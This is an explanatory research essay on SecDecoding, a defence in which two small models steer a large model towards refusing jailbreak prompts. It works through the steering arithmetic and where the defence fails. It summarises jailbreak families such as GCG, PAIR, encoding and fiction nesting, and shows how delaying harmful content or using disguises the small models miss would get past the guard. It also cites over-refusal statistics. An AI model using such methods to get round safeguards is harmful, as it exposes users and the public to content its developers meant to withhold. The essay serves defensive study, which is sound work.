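# How far safety steering by small models depends on their recognising new jailbreak prompts

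## Small models as safety guides for a large model

A decoding-time defence protects a large language model (LLM) from misuse by changing how it picks each next word, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). Some of these defences use two much smaller language models that process the same text. The small base model is an ordinary language model, and the small expert is a copy of it fine-tuned (trained a little further) to refuse harmful requests. The defence adds the difference between this auxiliary pair's predictions to the predictions of the large model it protects, the target model. If the request is harmful, this should push the target model towards a refusal.

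Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, built a defence of this kind, using auxiliary models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to guard target models of up to 72 billion. The main weakness they named is that the small models have to recognise a harmful request before their predictions can differ usefully, and people keep finding new ways to disguise such requests.

### Tokens, logits and refusals

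An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model processes everything written so far, the user's prompt and its own unfinished answer, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits. If "Sure" scores two points above "Sorry", it is about 7.4 times as probable ($e^2$); at five points the factor is about 148. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the decoder adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Ordinary decoding never revises earlier tokens, so an answer that has begun with "Sure"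 has to continue from there.

A model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful request as readily as any other text. Developers therefore add safety training, usually a mix of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. Models trained this way learn to refuse harmful requests, and their refusals can be very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Some newer models behave differently. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how GPT-5's training moved away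 from flat refusal towards partial answers that contain nothing a wrongdoer could act on. SecDecoding uses the older approach and steers a model towards refusal phrases.

### Jailbreak prompts and how researchers count them

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a model past its safety training, so that it produces content its developers meant it to withhold. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, sort the known methods into six families. The attacks that matter for small-model defences are these:

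- GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), searches automatically for a suffix that makes a compliant answer more probable.
- *AutoDAN* (2023) evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), has a second language model rewrite the request again and again.
- *DeepInception* (2023) buries the request in fiction nested inside fiction.
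- ReNeLLM, from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), rewords the request and then sets it in a different scenario.
- Translation attacks, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, examined, put the request into another language.
- Encoding attacks write it in another notation; *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, as an example.
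- H-CoT and Mousetrap target models that reason in writing before they answer. H-CoT hijacks that reasoning, and Mousetrap, from *A Mousetrap* (2025), ties the request to a chain of reasoning steps.

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt give two reasons why such attacks succeed. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for being safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a large body of text and safety from a much smaller one, so it can understand requests in forms that its safety training did not cover, the clearest example being encoded text. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually but may not resist together. The mismatch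 could be different for a small expert, because its safety training may be narrower still, but it may also fail to understand a disguised request at all.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. ASR depends on how harmfulness is judged. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. The SecDecoding experiments counted every answer that lacked a phrase from a list of refusals as a successful attack. This method counts harmless but garbled replies as successes and misses answers that include a refusal but go on to give the instructions. ASR also depends on whether the attacker sends a single prompt or holds a whole conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), researchers at Cisco tested 15 flagship models both ways. The ASR of Gemini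 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with conversations, and that of GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits to nearly 25%.

Resistance to jailbreaks now varies widely between models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system the institute had tested, though experts took longer to find them in some models. The non-profit FAR.AI later ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these attacks found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

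A defence can reduce ASR to zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The standard test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Llama-2-70b-chat with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, while GPT-4 refused 6.4%. *XSTest* attributes the errors to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. This matters for small experts too, because a model that reacts to the word "kill" can seem to recognise harm until someone phrases the harm differently.

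### Why defences act on the first few tokens

Much of the safety comes from the uniform openings that Qi and colleagues counted. They made base models with no safety training begin each answer with a refusal phrase and then continue freely. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers in 68.6% of cases without a forced opening, and in 2.1% when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4% and 1.0%. A model that has never learned to refuse will still finish a refusal started for it, because in ordinary text such openings are nearly always followed by a refusal.

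Qi and colleagues gave safety-trained models the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and the attack success rate (ASR) climbed from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. They also compared these models' token-by-token predictions along harmful answers with those of counterparts without safety training. The predictions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

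Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the pattern arises because training changes a model least where it already predicts the right token with confidence. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can predict the rest of it. If it gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the matrix of derivatives of its probabilities with respect to its logits has a squared norm below $2\varepsilon$, which shrinks the training signal passing through that matrix. Most of the learning therefore happens on the opening tokens. The assumption of near-certainty is an idealisation. Lyu and colleagues regard exact-token probabilities of around one half as already high for open-ended prose, and they claim only a softer version of the effect for real models.

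If the opening of an answer has so much influence on the rest, it is also the easiest place to intervene. In a preliminary trial with 100 jailbreak prompts collected from real use, *SecDecoding* forced answers to begin with "I'm", which cut the ASR from 85% to 19% for Qwen2-7B and from 85% to 38% for Vicuna-7B. An earlier defence, *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), gives an example of Vicuna-7B under a GCG attack in which "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the top candidates. A defence then only has to raise the probability of a token that is already a top candidate. SafeDecoding does this for the first few tokens and then lets the model generate normally, while SecDecoding gradually reduces its influence as the answer grows.

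It is less certain how far the shallow picture holds today. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still presents it as the known condition of current models, while the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds only that the evidence is compatible with the hypothesis in selected models and settings. Different training can produce deeper safety alignment. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, compared with a standard method.

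Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they write a chain of thought before the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains for each of 1,946 prompts and several answers for each chain, using four open models. Fixing the chain removed much of the variation in whether a model refused, so the decision cannot always have been made before the reasoning began. On prompts where the chain mattered most, the first few sentences usually determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, while GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. A defence that acts only once the visible answer begins may therefore be too late for such models.

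### Where the arithmetic comes from

The argument for small guides is mainly that they cost less. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters is expensive, must be repeated for each new target model, and is impossible for outsiders when the weights are private. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model* (2026) gives this dependence on retraining as the reason for the growing interest in safety methods that work during decoding. SafeDecoding still fine-tuned a copy of the target model. A small expert is cheaper to train and can also serve as a draft model, which quickly proposes text for the large model to check. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) use theirs this way in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* to speed up generation.

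The method of combining the models is older than its use against jailbreaks. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to control the tone of generated text. They trained an "expert" on desirable text and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text, and computed the next-token probabilities as

$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

where $z$ stands for the large model's logits, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ for those of the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push. Size hardly mattered in their toxicity test. The chance that GPT-2 Large would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.520 to 0.118 with the smallest pair, and to 0.128 with the largest. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, then used a chat model and its untuned original as the pair. With 7-billion-parameter models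 they closed 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama2-70B and its official chat version, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

These precedents are encouraging, but the toxicity tests in both works used undisguised prompts. DExperts was also less effective when the prompt strongly favoured the opposite kind of output, as jailbreak prompts are designed to do. With the largest pair of steering models, steering towards positive sentiment gave about 94% positive continuations after neutral prompts but only 36% after negative ones.

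### The claim as an argument

The claim about small models comes from the limitations section of SecDecoding. Wang and colleagues state there that their method assumes small models, the safety-tuned one above all, which reliably identify harmful inputs and express the distinction in their output distributions. Its overall robustness, they conclude, is "constrained by how well these small models can generalize" to new kinds of adversarial prompt. As an argument, this has four premises:

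1. Under attack, the target model on its own would comply. It scores complying above refusing, and the gap in logits is the margin that a defence has to overcome.
2. The auxiliary pair adds information only through its divergence, that is, how far the predictions of the two small models differ at a given step.
3. The divergence is large enough, and points the right way, only if the small expert recognises the harm and expresses it.
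4. Attackers can produce attack forms that small models do not recognise.

Therefore the defence is no more robust than the pair's ability to generalise to new attack forms.

A model recognises a harmful request if it internally distinguishes it from harmless ones, and expresses that recognition if the distinction appears in its next-token probabilities. A model can recognise harm without expressing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), probes of models' internal states found a clear signal of harm when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, but a much weaker one at the tokens of the answer itself. A small expert might likewise recognise a harmful request and still begin its answer with "Sure".

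The first premise limits the conclusion to attacks that the target model would not refuse unaided, since for other attacks it does not matter whether the small models miss them. The second follows almost directly from arithmetic. If the small expert and its base model produce identical logits, these cancel out and the target model writes what it would have written anyway. The third is the most open to dispute because of its "only if". A small expert that refused anything unfamiliar would diverge from its base model without recognising harm, although it would also refuse too many harmless requests. The fourth depends on how well small models handle disguises that were absent from their training data. The following sections test these premises in turn, beginning with the arithmetic.

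## How the difference between two small models changes the next word

SafeDecoding, the older of the two defences, uses a full-size expert instead of small models. Xu and colleagues made the expert by fine-tuning a copy of the target model, so a target of 7 billion parameters had an expert of the same size. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

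At the first token of an answer, both models rank the whole vocabulary. The algorithm goes down the two rankings until they have at least five tokens in common and discards everything else. It then gives each remaining token $x$ a new score:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the target's probability for the token, $p'$ is the expert's, and the strength $\alpha$ is fixed at 3. The decoder rescales the scores so that they add up to one, then picks the first token. It does the same for the second token, and from the third onwards the target model generates the text alone.

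Xu and colleagues steered only the first two tokens for two reasons. Steering every token could make answers to harmless questions too cautious, and it would require running two full-sized models for the whole answer. Their defence added 3% to Llama2's generation time and 7% to Vicuna's. In their tests on Vicuna, steering more tokens or steering more strongly made little further difference to safety. However, stopping early can let the model refuse at first and then comply, which happened in 31 of 250 responses.

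An expert that would usually comply can still make the target refuse, provided that the refusal token is among the shared candidates. Suppose that an answer can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and that the target gives the refusal almost no probability. At $\alpha = 3$, the refusal becomes the more likely opening once the expert gives it a probability above about one in six.

A much smaller expert can't simply replace the large one in this formula. Its predictions differ from the target's in many ways unrelated to safety, and the formula would add all of those differences to the answer. SecDecoding therefore compares the small expert with the small base model it came from. Most of what the two have in common cancels out, and the remaining difference should mainly reflect the safety fine-tuning.

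### SecDecoding's calculation at each token

All three models in SecDecoding process the same text, consisting of the prompt and the answer so far. They normally need the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so that each logit of the auxiliary pair corresponds to a logit of the target. At step $t$ the small base model produces logits $z^b_t$ and the small expert produces $z^e_t$. Subtracting one from the other gives the safety signal:

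$$\Delta z_t = z^e_t - z^b_t$$

The difference between the two small models is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. A positive number means safety fine-tuning raised that token's score in the small model, and a negative number means it lowered the score.

The algorithm next decides how strongly to apply the signal. For this it measures the divergence of the auxiliary pair, though only on a hand-written list of "safety tokens":

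$$d_t = \sum_{i \in I_t} \left| p^e_t(i) - p^b_t(i) \right|$$

The set $I_t$ contains the tokens on the list to which at least one of the small models gives a probability of $\theta$ or more. Wang and colleagues do not state the value of $\theta$. They call $d_t$ a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. But their formula only adds up absolute differences in probability, without accounting for how far apart two tokens are in meaning.

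The list contains refusal words such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "unethical", but also "Sure", "can", "with" and the comma. Wang and colleagues also split longer phrases, such as "I am not able to", into tokens and added every token to the list. So $d$ can rise because the two small models assign different probabilities to an everyday word.

A list of this kind can also miss a real disagreement. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-token probabilities of safety-trained models on harmful and harmless prompts, and kept the 500 tokens whose average probabilities differed most. Refusal words captured only a small part of the difference and failed to separate the two kinds of prompt, but the 500 tokens separated them clearly. The models tested had 7 billion parameters or more, so the result may not carry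 over to a model of 1 billion. If it does, an attack could change a small expert's probabilities mostly on tokens that SecDecoding does not count.

The divergence then enters the formula for the signal strength:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}} \cdot \left(1 - e^{-\beta d_t}\right) \cdot e^{-\gamma (t-1)}$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{base}} = 10$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. The first factor, $\alpha_{\text{base}}$, is the maximum strength. The second factor, which uses $\beta$, is zero when the small models agree on the listed tokens and approaches one as they diverge. It is 0.39 at $d = 0.05$ and 0.95 at $d = 0.3$. The third factor, which uses $\gamma$, halves the signal about every 14 tokens of the answer.

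Finally, the algorithm adds the scaled signal to the target's own logits $z^T_t$:

$$\tilde z_t = z^T_t + \alpha_t\,\Delta z_t$$

The softmax turns the result into probabilities, the decoder picks a token, and all three models process the extended text for the next step. Once $\alpha$ falls below one millionth, ordinary decoding resumes without the two small models.

Running three models slows generation. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama3, SecDecoding reduced the speed from 7.2 tokens per second to 2.3. Wang and colleagues brought it back to 7.2 by also using the small expert as a draft model. The formula above uses logits, but their pseudocode for this faster version appears to add the scaled difference between the small models' probabilities to the target's probabilities, as SafeDecoding does. The calculations below use the logit formula.

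### When the answer flips to a refusal

Take again the simplified case with two possible next tokens, $R$ for one that opens a refusal and $C$ for one that opens a compliant answer. Under attack the target prefers $C$, and its margin is $m = z^T_C - z^T_R$. Adding the scaled safety signal changes the gap between the two scores to

$$\tilde z_R - \tilde z_C = -m + \alpha\,\big[(z^e_R - z^e_C) - (z^b_R - z^b_C)\big]$$

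The expression in square brackets is the number that decides the outcome. Call it $\delta$. Because the gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, it can also be written as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{p^e_R}{p^e_C} - \ln\frac{p^b_R}{p^b_C}$$

In words, $\delta$ is the small expert's log-odds of refusing over complying, minus the small base model's. The target's first choice flips to a refusal when

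$$\alpha\,\delta > m$$

In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues rewrite their formula so that steering multiplies the large model's probability for each token by $(P^{+}/P^{-})^{\alpha}$, where $P^{+}$ is the expert's probability for that token and $P^{-}$ is the anti-expert's. The effect of the expert's probability therefore depends on how it compares with the anti-expert's.

The condition doesn't exclude any token, however low a probability the target model gives it. Liu, Han and colleagues saw this when they steered untuned Llama2 models by proxy on mathematics problems. Their small expert had learned to put four hash signs before each final answer, a format that an untuned model would hardly ever produce. They reported that more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers had it. *DExperts*, by contrast, first removed every token to which the large model gave a low probability, so steering could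 only reorder the rest. The formula for SecDecoding has no such filter. This helps against attacks that push refusals far down the ranking, but it also means that a misguided signal can promote tokens that make no sense in context.

Suppose now that the target has a margin of 5, so that without a defence it would refuse with a probability of only 0.7%. The small base model refuses with a probability of 0.10, and the answer is at its first token. For simplicity, let $d$ count only the refusal token. The outcome then depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the small expert:

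| Small expert's refusal probability | $d$ | $\alpha$ | $\delta$ | Push ($\alpha\delta$) | Target's refusal probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 9.98 | 3.04 | 30.4 | almost 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 6.32 | 0.81 | 5.1 | 53% |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.81 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.0% |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.30 | −0.55 | −1.8 | 0.1% |

An expert that clearly recognises the attack and refuses produces a push six times as large as needed. That would be enough to make even a target much more likely to comply refuse instead.

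When the small expert has only a 0.20 probability of refusing, its push is just enough to make the target prefer to refuse. SecDecoding can therefore turn a weak tendency to refuse in a small model into a refusal by a large one, as Wang and colleagues intended. After they fine-tuned three models for safety, the probability of refusal tokens rose even when the tuned model still gave a harmful answer. However, they tested this on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, not on the much smaller ones that generate the signal. The outcome also depends on how the token is picked. With greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used throughout, the target always refuses if refusal is even slightly more likely than compliance, while sampling would let nearly half of the answers through.

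When the small expert's refusal probability is 0.12, it is still more likely to refuse than its base model, but the target's refusal probability hardly changes. In the last row, the small expert is less likely to refuse than its base model, and the defence makes the attack slightly more likely to succeed. This can happen because $d$ is a sum of absolute differences, so it measures how much the two models differ but not which is more likely to refuse. A difference in the wrong direction therefore also raises $\alpha$.

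If the list of safety tokens also includes the compliant opening "Sure", each shift in probability counts twice. The push then becomes about 7.0 in the second row, 0.68 in the third and −3.1 in the fourth. The pattern across the rows stays the same, but the harmful push grows along with the helpful ones.

Since $\alpha$ cannot exceed 10, $\delta$ must be more than a tenth of the margin. With the same base model, the small expert's refusal probability must be about 0.27 for a margin of 10 and about 0.46 for a margin of 20. SafeDecoding's formula, which works on probabilities, would require about 0.17 in the two-token case at any of these margins. A strong attack on the target thus raises the refusal probability that SecDecoding's small expert needs, even if the attack has no effect on the small expert. Wang and colleagues do not report their targets' margins, so it is hard to know which of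 these cases is typical.

The expert can recognise an attack without diverging much from the small base model. If the base model already refuses an attack with a probability of 0.95 and the expert with 0.97, both have recognised it, but $d$ is only 0.02 and the push is about 1, far below the margin. The size of the push therefore depends on the choice of base model. For the Llama3 targets, Wang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model that other developers had modified to stop it refusing, so the expert can diverge from it widely. For Qwen2 they used the ordinary instruction-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, which may already refuse some requests.

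With a real vocabulary, a refusal token has to score higher than every compliant token, and "I" can begin either kind of answer. The condition also has to hold for more than one step, until the answer is clearly becoming a refusal. In the second row of the table, the decay alone would reduce the push to 4.9 at the second token, which is less than the original margin. This does no harm if the first token was "Sorry", because the target's own probabilities will have shifted towards refusal by then. But the weaker push could determine whether the target refuses if the first token was an ambiguous "I".

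### Why a weak signal fades so quickly

Between the second and third rows, the small expert's shift in refusal probability falls to a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.02. The push falls further, to about a fourteenth, because the shift enters the calculation twice. It determines both $\delta$, the direction and size of the preference, and $\alpha$, the strength with which SecDecoding applies that preference.

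For small shifts, one can replace both curves with straight lines. If $p$ is the base model's refusal probability and the expert's is higher by $d$, then $1 - e^{-\beta d} \approx \beta d$ and $\delta \approx d / \big(p(1-p)\big)$. At the first token the push is therefore roughly

$$\alpha\,\delta \approx \frac{\alpha_{\text{base}}\,\beta}{p\,(1-p)}\; d^{2}$$

The push shrinks with the square of the divergence. In the worked example, halving the divergence $d$ from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the push from 0.37 to 0.10, close to a quarter. With a fixed strength of 10, the push would shrink only in proportion to $d$, and the small expert in the third row would contribute 2.0 instead of 0.37. That would be enough for a margin of 1 or 2, but not for a margin of 5.

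Wang and colleagues made the steering strength variable to protect ordinary use. On a harmless prompt the two small models should nearly agree, and squaring a small disagreement brings it close to zero, so the target answers as it normally would. In their tests on Qwen2-7B, ordinary answers scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for quality without a defence, 4.32 with SecDecoding and 3.92 with SafeDecoding. The SafeDecoding score may be a little unfair, since they say they did not tune that method extensively. Still, the design protects ordinary answers by accepting a weaker response to attacks that the small models only half recognise.

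It also helps when the probabilities are tiny, because ratios can then be misleading. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a refusal from 0.1% to 1%, $\delta$ is 2.3, nearly three times as large as in the second row of the table, even though the change hardly affects what the small expert writes. A fixed strength of 10 would produce a push of 23, while SecDecoding produces a push of about 2.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, examine a related weakness in defences that steer a model towards writing secure code. These methods steer by a ratio or a difference between two models, which does not show whether the expert is confident in its prediction. In CoSec+, an earlier method, the expert proposes a token, and the method accepts it if the large model's probability for it, divided by the expert's, is above a threshold. They show that a proposal therefore passes more easily when the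 expert gives it less probability. When the input is unfamiliar to the expert and it spreads its probability thinly over the vocabulary, it mostly injects noise.

SecDecoding does not use this acceptance rule for steering, but its variable strength offers some protection, since two equally uncertain small models should produce a small $d$. The protection fails if only one of them is uncertain. Suppose that, on an unfamiliar prompt, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 90%, while the expert, because of its fine-tuning, gives it 50% and scatters the rest over unrelated words. Then $d$ is at least 0.4 and $\alpha$ at least 9.8, close to its maximum. The signal steers the target strongly away from "Sure" without favouring a refusal in particular, so the target may switch to a different compliant opening or to something incoherent. Hu and colleagues address this by ignoring the expert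 whenever the probability of its top token falls below a set level, but SecDecoding has no equivalent check.

### How the defence switches itself off

The second premise of the argument was that the auxiliary pair adds information only through the divergence between its two models. SecDecoding's formulas are stricter and require the models to diverge on the listed tokens, because the signal strength $\alpha$ depends on divergence there. If the models agree on all of those tokens, $\alpha = 0$ and the rest of the signal is multiplied by zero, however informative it is.

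If fine-tuning has taught the small expert nothing about the disguise used in a new attack, both models in the auxiliary pair predict the same continuation, as they would on a harmless prompt, and $d$ stays near zero. The algorithm cannot distinguish this case from a safe request, so it withdraws the steering. Wang and colleagues write that once $\alpha$ falls below one millionth, "we assume adequate sequence length or input security", but the assumption of input security is false for an attack that the small expert fails to recognise.

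The threshold of one millionth is very low. Decay alone would bring the defence to it by about the 324th token, even if the small models disagreed completely. For agreement between the models to end the defence at the first token, $d$ would have to fall below about one hundred-millionth, and two different models will hardly ever agree so closely by chance. The defence is more likely to end because of $\theta$. If neither small model gives any listed token a probability of at least $\theta$, the set $I_t$ is empty, $d$ is exactly zero, and the defence ends at once.

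Taken literally, the rule could make the auxiliary pair drop out very early in a compliant answer. "Sure" and the comma are on the list, but "here" is not. If the target has written "Sure," and both small models give "here" a high probability, no listed token may reach $\theta$, and the pair would drop out at the third token. Whether this happens in practice depends on the unstated value of $\theta$.

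The published description of SecDecoding includes no way to restart it. According to the main text, it "ends" and standard decoding resumes, and neither the pseudocode nor the settings in the appendix include a restart. Wang and colleagues promised to release their code, which could show whether the implementation keeps computing $\alpha$ at every step and would therefore be able to resume. Wang and colleagues' *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, a different defence, allows switching in both directions.

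A restart would in any case help only near the beginning of an answer. The decay limits $\alpha$ to 0.86 by the 50th token and to 0.07 by the 100th. At 0.07, even the small expert in the first row of the table could add only about 0.2 to the target's preference for refusing. If an attack delays the harmful part of an answer, for example by asking for a long harmless story first, the auxiliary pair would therefore do almost nothing to prevent that part. The experiments on SecDecoding could not have shown this, because Wang and colleagues cut off answers to attack prompts after 32 tokens, when $\alpha$ could still reach 2.1.

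They did record that the disagreement was large at the start of an answer and declined over the first ten steps, which they take as a sign that the signal had steered the target towards safer text. That may be right, but the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described produces the same decline even along harmful answers. Two models can come to agree because the opening has determined what follows, whether the answer is safe or harmful. A falling $d$ is therefore weak evidence that the defence has worked.

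### Why a push on the first words can be enough

Given how quickly the signal fades, SecDecoding depends on the opening to carry the rest of the answer. The trial with forced openings gives some support for this. Besides "I'm", Wang and colleagues tried four other openings, and they also tested a Llama model. The labels on their chart give these attack success rates:

| Forced opening | Qwen2-7B | Llama | Vicuna-7B |
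|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 53% | 85% |
| "I" | 46% | 43% | 70% |
| "As" | 51% | 43% | 83% |
| "I am" | 49% | 51% | 80% |
| "I can" | 25% | 21% | 66% |
| "I'm" | 19% | 40% | 38% |

Every opening lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of every model, though it is unclear which Llama model was tested, since the paper's text refers to Llama3-8B and its chart to Llama2. Even a bare "I", which commits the model to very little, nearly halved the ASR for Qwen2. For such a model, a defence that only replaces "Sure" with "I" already stops many of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

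The effect varies with the model and the opening, though. "As" had little effect on Vicuna, and "I am" had little effect on Llama. In Wang and colleagues' own results, "I am" did worse than "I" for all three models, which does not support their conclusion that longer or more explicit openings help more.

The contrast between "I'm" and "I am" is stranger still, because the two mean the same. For Qwen2, "I'm" left an ASR of 19% and "I am" left one of 49%. Part of the gap may come from how refusals were counted. If Wang and colleagues used the same list of refusal phrases here as in their main experiments, any answer containing "I'm an" or "I'm just" counted as a refusal, while "I am an" counted only as part of a longer phrase about being an AI language model. A reply that began "I'm an experienced chemist" and went on to give instructions would then have counted as safe, but the same reply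 with "I am" would have counted as a successful attack. The sharp drop for "I'm" should therefore be treated with some caution.

Better evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who forced base models to begin with a refusal and had GPT-4 judge the answers instead of relying on a list of phrases. A longer opening did help in these tests. After "I apologize", Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers in 14.4% of cases and Gemma-7B in 14.1%. When the opening continued with "but I cannot", these rates fell to the 2.1% and 1.0% given earlier. The extra words rule out replies that apologise and then comply. However, the prompts were plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak to push the model back towards compliance.

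The opening of an answer seems to have an influence even when a model does not write from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a blank or scrambled answer and fill in all its positions over a series of steps. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that forcing a refusal phrase into such an answer at the first step made base models much safer wherever the phrase was placed, though the gain was largest at the beginning. Forcing a compliant phrase into the answers of safety-trained models made them less safe, and the effect was again largest at the beginning.

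A defence can also fail at the early tokens. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) examines systems in which a draft model proposes text and the large model, for speed, accepts some tokens it would not have chosen itself. As the checking became looser, resistance to jailbreaks declined sooner and faster than general answer quality. The study attributes this to the outsized effect of the first tokens. A small model that influences the opening can therefore do a lot of good or harm, depending on what it predicts there.

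None of the forced openings could serve as a defence by itself, because a model that began every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" would be useless. SecDecoding must raise the probability of a refusal only for harmful requests. The small expert is the only part of the system that adds to the target's existing ability to distinguish these requests from others.

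## Recognising harm and showing it in the output probabilities

The small expert differs from the small base model only in having had one short round of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 36 harmful prompts in 18 categories and 18 harmless questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries. The harmful prompts are the same ones Xu and colleagues used for SafeDecoding, and Wang and colleagues don't mention any jailbreak disguises among them.

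A larger model from the same family generated the refusals, because small models refuse less reliably, and DeepSeek-V3 checked that each refusal was explicit. The small model itself generated the answers to the harmless questions. This keeps the expert close to its base model on ordinary prompts, where any difference between them would disturb the target's answers. Training went through the 54 examples twice, one at a time, for at most 108 updates.

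This protects the target only if the expert recognises a harmful request, its next-token probabilities reflect that recognition, and they differ from the small base model's as a result. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

### What 54 examples can teach

Such a small set might teach a model to recognise harm that it used to miss, or it might only make the model more likely to refuse what it already recognised as harmful. The difference matters for new attacks because plain requests are very unlikely to teach a model to recognise harm under disguises that none of them contains, but a greater tendency to refuse could carry over to any disguised request that the small base model already recognises as harmful.

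The closest evidence comes from an experiment that trained models to comply with harmful requests rather than refuse them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then accepted other harmful requests too, but a measure of how harmful those requests were in the models' internal representations hardly changed. A few hundred examples can therefore change whether a model complies with harmful requests without much changing whether it recognises them as harmful. However, the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and learning to refuse may not work the same way as learning to comply.

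SecDecoding's Llama pair fits this picture well. Its small base model is labelled "abliterated", which usually means that someone has removed the internal feature through which the model refuses, although Wang and colleagues describe the change as fine-tuning. If the model could still recognise harm after that change, training on the 36 refusals only had to restore the missing response. The expert more likely learned to refuse more readily than to recognise harm better, but Wang and colleagues have not shown this, because they did not examine the small models' internals before and after training on the refusals.

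### Four ways the pair can respond

An expert that recognises an attack and refuses it helps the target only if the small base model responds differently. The table uses the same simplified case as before, with one refusal token, one compliant token and a divergence $d$ that counts only the refusal token, all at the start of the answer. The numbers in brackets are refusal probabilities.

| Small base model | Small expert | $d$ | Push towards refusal |
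|---|---|---|---|
| Complies (0.10) | Refuses (0.70) | 0.60 | 30.4 |
| Complies (0.04) | Complies (0.05) | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Refuses (0.95) | Refuses (0.96) | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Refuses (0.90) | Complies (0.30) | 0.60 | −30.4 |

SecDecoding's design assumes the top case. The middle two cases leave the target model almost unaffected, whether both small models fail to recognise the attack or both recognise it.

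An attack tailored to the target might fail on both small models. Wang and colleagues built most of their attack prompts for the Qwen2 targets against Qwen2-7B, and a suffix optimised for that model may not work on a related model with 1.5 billion parameters. The safety-trained base model in the Qwen2 pair might then refuse along with the expert, and the signal would nearly vanish. SecDecoding's low attack success rates for Qwen2-7B suggest that this was uncommon in the tests, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often each combination occurred.

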